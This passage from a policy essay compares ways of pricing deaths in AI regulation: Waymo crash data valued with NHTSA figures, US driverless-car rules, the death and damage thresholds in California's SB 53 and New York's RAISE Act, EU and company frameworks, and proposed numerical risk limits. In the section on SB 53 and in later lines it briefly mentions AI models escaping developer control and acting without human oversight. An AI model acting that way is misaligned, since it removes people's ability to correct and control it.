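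Forecasts of smaller harms could eventually give some idea of whose judgement to trust about an AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts expect cybercrime losses in 2031 to be about 52% higher if AI advances rapidly than if it advances slowly. These forecasts can be compared with the actual losses, though a good forecaster of cybercrime may still be wrong about extinction.

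### People the sum leaves out

An American agency that counts only American deaths ignores about 96% of the people an AI catastrophe could kill, and it also leaves out future generations. This matters little for a measure that already passes a cost-benefit test, since counting more people's safety would usually strengthen the case for it. But it can lead the agency to reject a measure whose worldwide benefits justify its cost.

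Suppose a safety project would cost $600 million and lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 10 million. It would be worth $469 million to Americans, so the United States should not pay for it alone. Chevalier notes that European estimates of the VSL are about half the American ones. At $7.1 million per life, the project would be worth another $320 million to the European Union's 450 million people, so it would be worth funding if the United States and the European Union shared the cost.

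Governments are hard to persuade to share the cost of preventing extinction, because everyone benefits whoever pays, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Chevalier finds that Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States, and that other countries spend almost nothing. She expects the problem to be worse for AI, because a country that ignores the danger can also profit from the technology. If one country slows down its AI companies, a poorer country that badly needs economic growth may speed up its own.

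Counting future generations would greatly increase the value of preventing extinction, but it would also mean counting the benefits AI could bring them. If a safety measure delayed a cure for cancer by ten years, regulators would have to count the future people it harmed as well as those it benefited.

### Avoiding the worst outcome

Some writers would not use a price when the worst outcome is extreme. Sunstein defends cost-benefit analysis for ordinary risks, but he sees a case for a different rule when officials can't say how likely a catastrophe is. Under that rule, they would choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, as long as the cost of doing so is not extreme.

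This rule needs no probabilities, but it gives little guidance on testing. Everyone could still die if the tests missed something, so the worst outcome is the same with or without them. Only a measure that removed the danger altogether, such as never building the most capable systems, would clearly do better. That would mean giving up the longer lives and faster growth that AI might bring, a loss that Sunstein's condition is meant to limit. Someone who ignored the condition would treat a one-in-a-trillion danger the same as a 10% one, as in Nordhaus's asteroid example.

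The precautionary principle, which is common in environmental law, is less demanding. It holds that scientific uncertainty doesn't justify delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that it is a general principle of international law and that, combined with the right to life in human rights law, it obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. They accept that scientists disagree about how likely extinction is and that lawyers still dispute what the principle requires.

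The argument is a good answer to officials who would do nothing until somebody can measure the risk, but it is less useful for deciding how much to do. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. A year's pause and a small research grant are both precautions, but on the assumptions above the pause would cost $310 billion. A government that accepted a legal duty to act would still have to decide whether the extra safety was worth the money.

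## How AI rules treat deaths so far

Regulators can already count self-driving car crashes, so they could assess this kind of AI the way they assess brakes and barriers, by putting a price on deaths. American regulators have mostly been removing old requirements instead, and two of their main proposals put no price on deaths. For the most powerful general-purpose AI models, lawmakers have set thresholds, such as 50 deaths, that determine when a company has extra duties.

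### Injuries avoided per million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had three crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over the same distance, based on human crash rates on the same kinds of street and adjusted for the districts where its cars drive most.

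The table uses the injury prices in NHTSA's automatic braking standard to put a dollar value on these crashes. It raises those prices in line with the VSL, which the US Department of Transportation has increased from $11.6 million to $14.2 million since the 2020 base year. It assumes one injured person per crash, with a grade 3 injury in the serious crashes and a grade 1 injury in the rest.

| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Price of each | Value of the difference |
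|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | $2.66 million | $540,000 |
| Other injuries | 3.56 | 0.66 | $81,000 | $234,000 |

The total is about $774,000 per million miles, or 77 cents a mile. It depends heavily on the medical grade of the serious injuries, which police don't record. They record whether a person seemed incapacitated. If those injuries were grade 2 on average, the total would be 36 cents a mile.

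The 77-cent figure applies to one more driverless car among human drivers. Waymo counts vehicles in crashes, so a crash between two human drivers appears twice in the human rate. Multiplying 77 cents by all the miles Americans drive would therefore count the benefit of preventing that crash twice.

These are a company's figures about its own product, but they are easier to check than most. Waymo has to report its crashes to NHTSA, and it publishes the list of crashes it used. Its researchers described the method in peer-reviewed papers, the latest covering 56.7 million miles. Insurance claims give similar results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent cars with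 modern safety features. The reinsurance company Swiss Re led the study with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent either.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports driverless crashes. It compares types of crash rather than crashes per mile, so it can't show how much safer the cars are, but its results are consistent with Waymo's.

### Too few miles to count deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars haven't driven far enough for a reliable one. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the US had 1.34 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2022. At that rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would lead to 3.6 deaths on average.

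Even if driverless cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, there would be about a 3% chance of no deaths over that distance and a 12% chance of at most one. A single death therefore wouldn't rule out that the cars were no better than people at avoiding fatal crashes. The national rate is also only a rough guide, since it includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

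If deaths fell by 95%, as crashes with serious injuries or deaths did, Waymo's cars would have prevented about 3.4 deaths, worth $49 million, or 18 cents a mile. Some of that value is already in the table, because its first row includes fatal crashes. As with automatic braking, most of the measurable benefit comes from preventing injuries.

The cars have also driven in easier conditions than human drivers face across the country. Quartz (2026) notes that they use only city roads that the company has mapped in advance, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Because the cars share software, a faulty update, unlike a human driver's mistake, could affect thousands of them on the same day. Their good record so far is weak evidence about the chance of such a failure, which would matter most to the risk of a large loss of life.

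### American rules for driverless cars

The Department of Transportation requires an economic analysis of every rule, but in *Economic Values Used in Analyses* it mentions using the VSL for only "some" of them. Its recent proposals on driverless cars show how an analysis can leave deaths out.

In January 2025 NHTSA (2025) proposed a voluntary programme called AV STEP. Companies would have submitted their driverless cars to independent assessment and reported regularly on the cars' performance. In return, the agency could have exempted them from some vehicle standards. NHTSA estimated the cost at $50.8 million over seven years, most of it borne by the companies. It described the safety benefits only in words, because it thought the technology too uncertain to quantify them.

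A break-even calculation would have been possible. At $14.2 million per death, and ignoring injuries, the programme had to prevent 3.6 deaths in seven years, or about one every two years. Nobody knew whether more reporting would prevent that many, but the target is low for a technology that might one day drive a large share of the country's cars.

NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, for reasons unrelated to how deaths are priced. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the agency expected few companies to join. Carmakers had complained that the reporting would cost them more than membership was worth, while the National Safety Council wanted the programme to be compulsory.

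NHTSA has been changing standards that assume a car has a driver. In March 2026 it proposed no longer requiring cars without a steering wheel or pedals to display which gear they are in. The agency states in *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) that it "has not quantified any potential benefits or costs." That is reasonable here, because removing a display that no driver would read shouldn't cause any deaths.

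A proposal that followed in June would drop the brake pedal requirement for such cars but keep the existing limits on stopping distance. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that the proposal doesn't cover whether the software brakes at the right moment. Most of the deaths that a driverless car might cause or prevent depend on decisions like when to brake.

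NHTSA plans to ask the public how it should test self-driving cars, according to the Office of Management and Budget's federal regulatory agenda. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reported on 3 December 2026 that the agency had begun trial tests at intersections with several companies, and that its head expected to finish the first changes to the old standards soon. A standard for how well the cars drive would be a natural place to use the VSL, because a stricter test would cost more and prevent more crashes.

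### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

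- "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people"
- more than $1 billion in damage to property, or loss of it

The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
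- escapes the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from lawful federal activity and from information already public in much the same form. It also excludes harm that a model caused in combination with other software, if the model didn't contribute materially to the harm.

New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same definition, with the same 50-person and $1 billion thresholds and the same single-incident requirement (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

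SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion resemble a VSL only by coincidence. Dividing the dollars by the people gives $20 million each, which is slightly high for a VSL. An earlier draft of the bill used more than 100 people and the same $1 billion, according to a California Assembly analysis. New York made a similar change to its original law, which referred to 100 or more people and at least $1 billion, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. If these thresholds set a price per life, both states would have doubled it from $10 million to $20 million by changing only the number of people.

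The definitions also treat a serious injury like a death, although NHTSA values a grade 3 injury at less than a fifth as much. The numbers determine which risks a company must address under the law, but nobody has to compare either number with the cost of a safety measure.

Under SB 53, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must publish summaries of their assessments when they release a model, and regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law doesn't specify how low a risk must be before a company may release a model.

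Pricing deaths can give a different result from applying SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Suppose one AI model has a 50% chance of causing an accident that kills 40 people, or 20 deaths on average, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping terrorists kill a million people, or 100 deaths on average. At $14.2 million per death, the expected losses are $284 million and $1.42 billion, and both would justify considerable spending on safety. Under SB 53, the accident is too small to be a catastrophic risk, however likely it is. The attack is large enough, but a company could argue about whether a 1 in 10,000 chance is "material".

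SB 53 sets a much lower threshold for reporting harm that has already happened. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and one person dies or is injured, the developer must report it within 15 days. If the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell the authorities within 24 hours.

### Definitions in Europe and in companies

The European Union's AI rules set no number of deaths at which a risk counts as catastrophic. The AI Act applies to "systemic risk", which must arise from the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models and be able to spread at scale through the products and services that use those models. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

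The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must specifically examine four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each, they define levels of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and explain which levels they consider acceptable. They may also use probability estimates. Signatories have ten days to report a death that their model may have caused.

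Companies have set much higher thresholds than the American states. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic used similar numbers in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2023. If we take OpenAI's thresholds as 2,000 people and $200 billion, and read them as a price, they come to $100 million per person, five times the figure from California's thresholds. An accident that killed 500 people would be well above California's threshold but below OpenAI's.

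No government appears to have published a cost-benefit analysis that prices the deaths a frontier AI rule would prevent, partly because the executive order requiring such analyses applies to federal agencies, while the main American rules are state laws. California's legislators wrote that developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but gave no method for calculating that proportion. New York's law lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write further rules, so that office could be the first to attempt such an analysis.

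### Proposals for numerical limits

Most AI companies use capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, proposes a more direct limit on risk. For example, a risk threshold might allow a model to increase the yearly probability of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people by no more than 1 in 100,000.

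Suppose ten groups attempt such an attack each year, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of success without AI. If a model raises that chance to ten in a million, the yearly probability of a successful attack rises by 9 in 100,000, which is nine times the limit. To stay within the limit, the company would have to keep each group's chance of success at or below two in a million.

No test can measure such small chances directly. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to release. In the example, the company would identify a skill that might double an attacker's chance of success, then test whether the model has it. They think risk thresholds should play a larger part if risk estimates improve, and that regulators have the most legitimate claim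 to set risk thresholds.

Researchers have since made other proposals for putting numbers on AI risk. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Siméon Campos and colleagues propose that companies first state how much risk they will tolerate, preferably as a probability and a severity. Companies would then use that limit to decide which test results trigger safeguards and what standards the safeguards must meet. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on companies to calculate, before building a highly advanced AI, the probability that they will lose control of it.

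A limit and a price can lead to different decisions. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and would remove all the extra risk from a model. The limit is the one above, and the price is $14.2 million per death:

| Rise in yearly probability | Deaths in an attack | Value of the safeguard per year | Required by the limit? | Worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 100,000 | 1,000 | $1.3 million | Yes | No |
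| 9 in 100,000 | 1 million | $1.3 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 in 100,000 | 1 million | $71 million | No | Yes |

The first row shows why some people prefer a limit. Like people who live beside a polluting factory, the victims never agreed to the risk and would get none of the savings. A limit also prevents a company from using predictions of enormous benefits from its model to justify almost any danger, which some of Jones's calculations would allow it to do.

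The third row is an argument for pricing deaths. The model is within the limit, so the company has no duty to do more, even though the safeguard is worth more than three times its cost. Pricing would also give a million deaths more weight than 1,000, which this limit does not.

A regulator could use both the limit and the price, as British safety officials do for other industries, applying the price only to risks below the limit. This approach would require the safeguard in all three rows. The regulator would still need to know the probabilities. If the true rise in the first row were 0.9 in 100,000 instead of 9, the model would be within the limit and the safeguard would be worth only $128,000 a year.

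Capability thresholds avoid some of this difficulty, because a company can test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen without knowing how many people will try. But the thresholds don't show how much the company should spend on safeguards once a model crosses one. SB 53 also leaves large developers to set these thresholds themselves, and a developer that sets one too high saves money while other people bear most of the risk.
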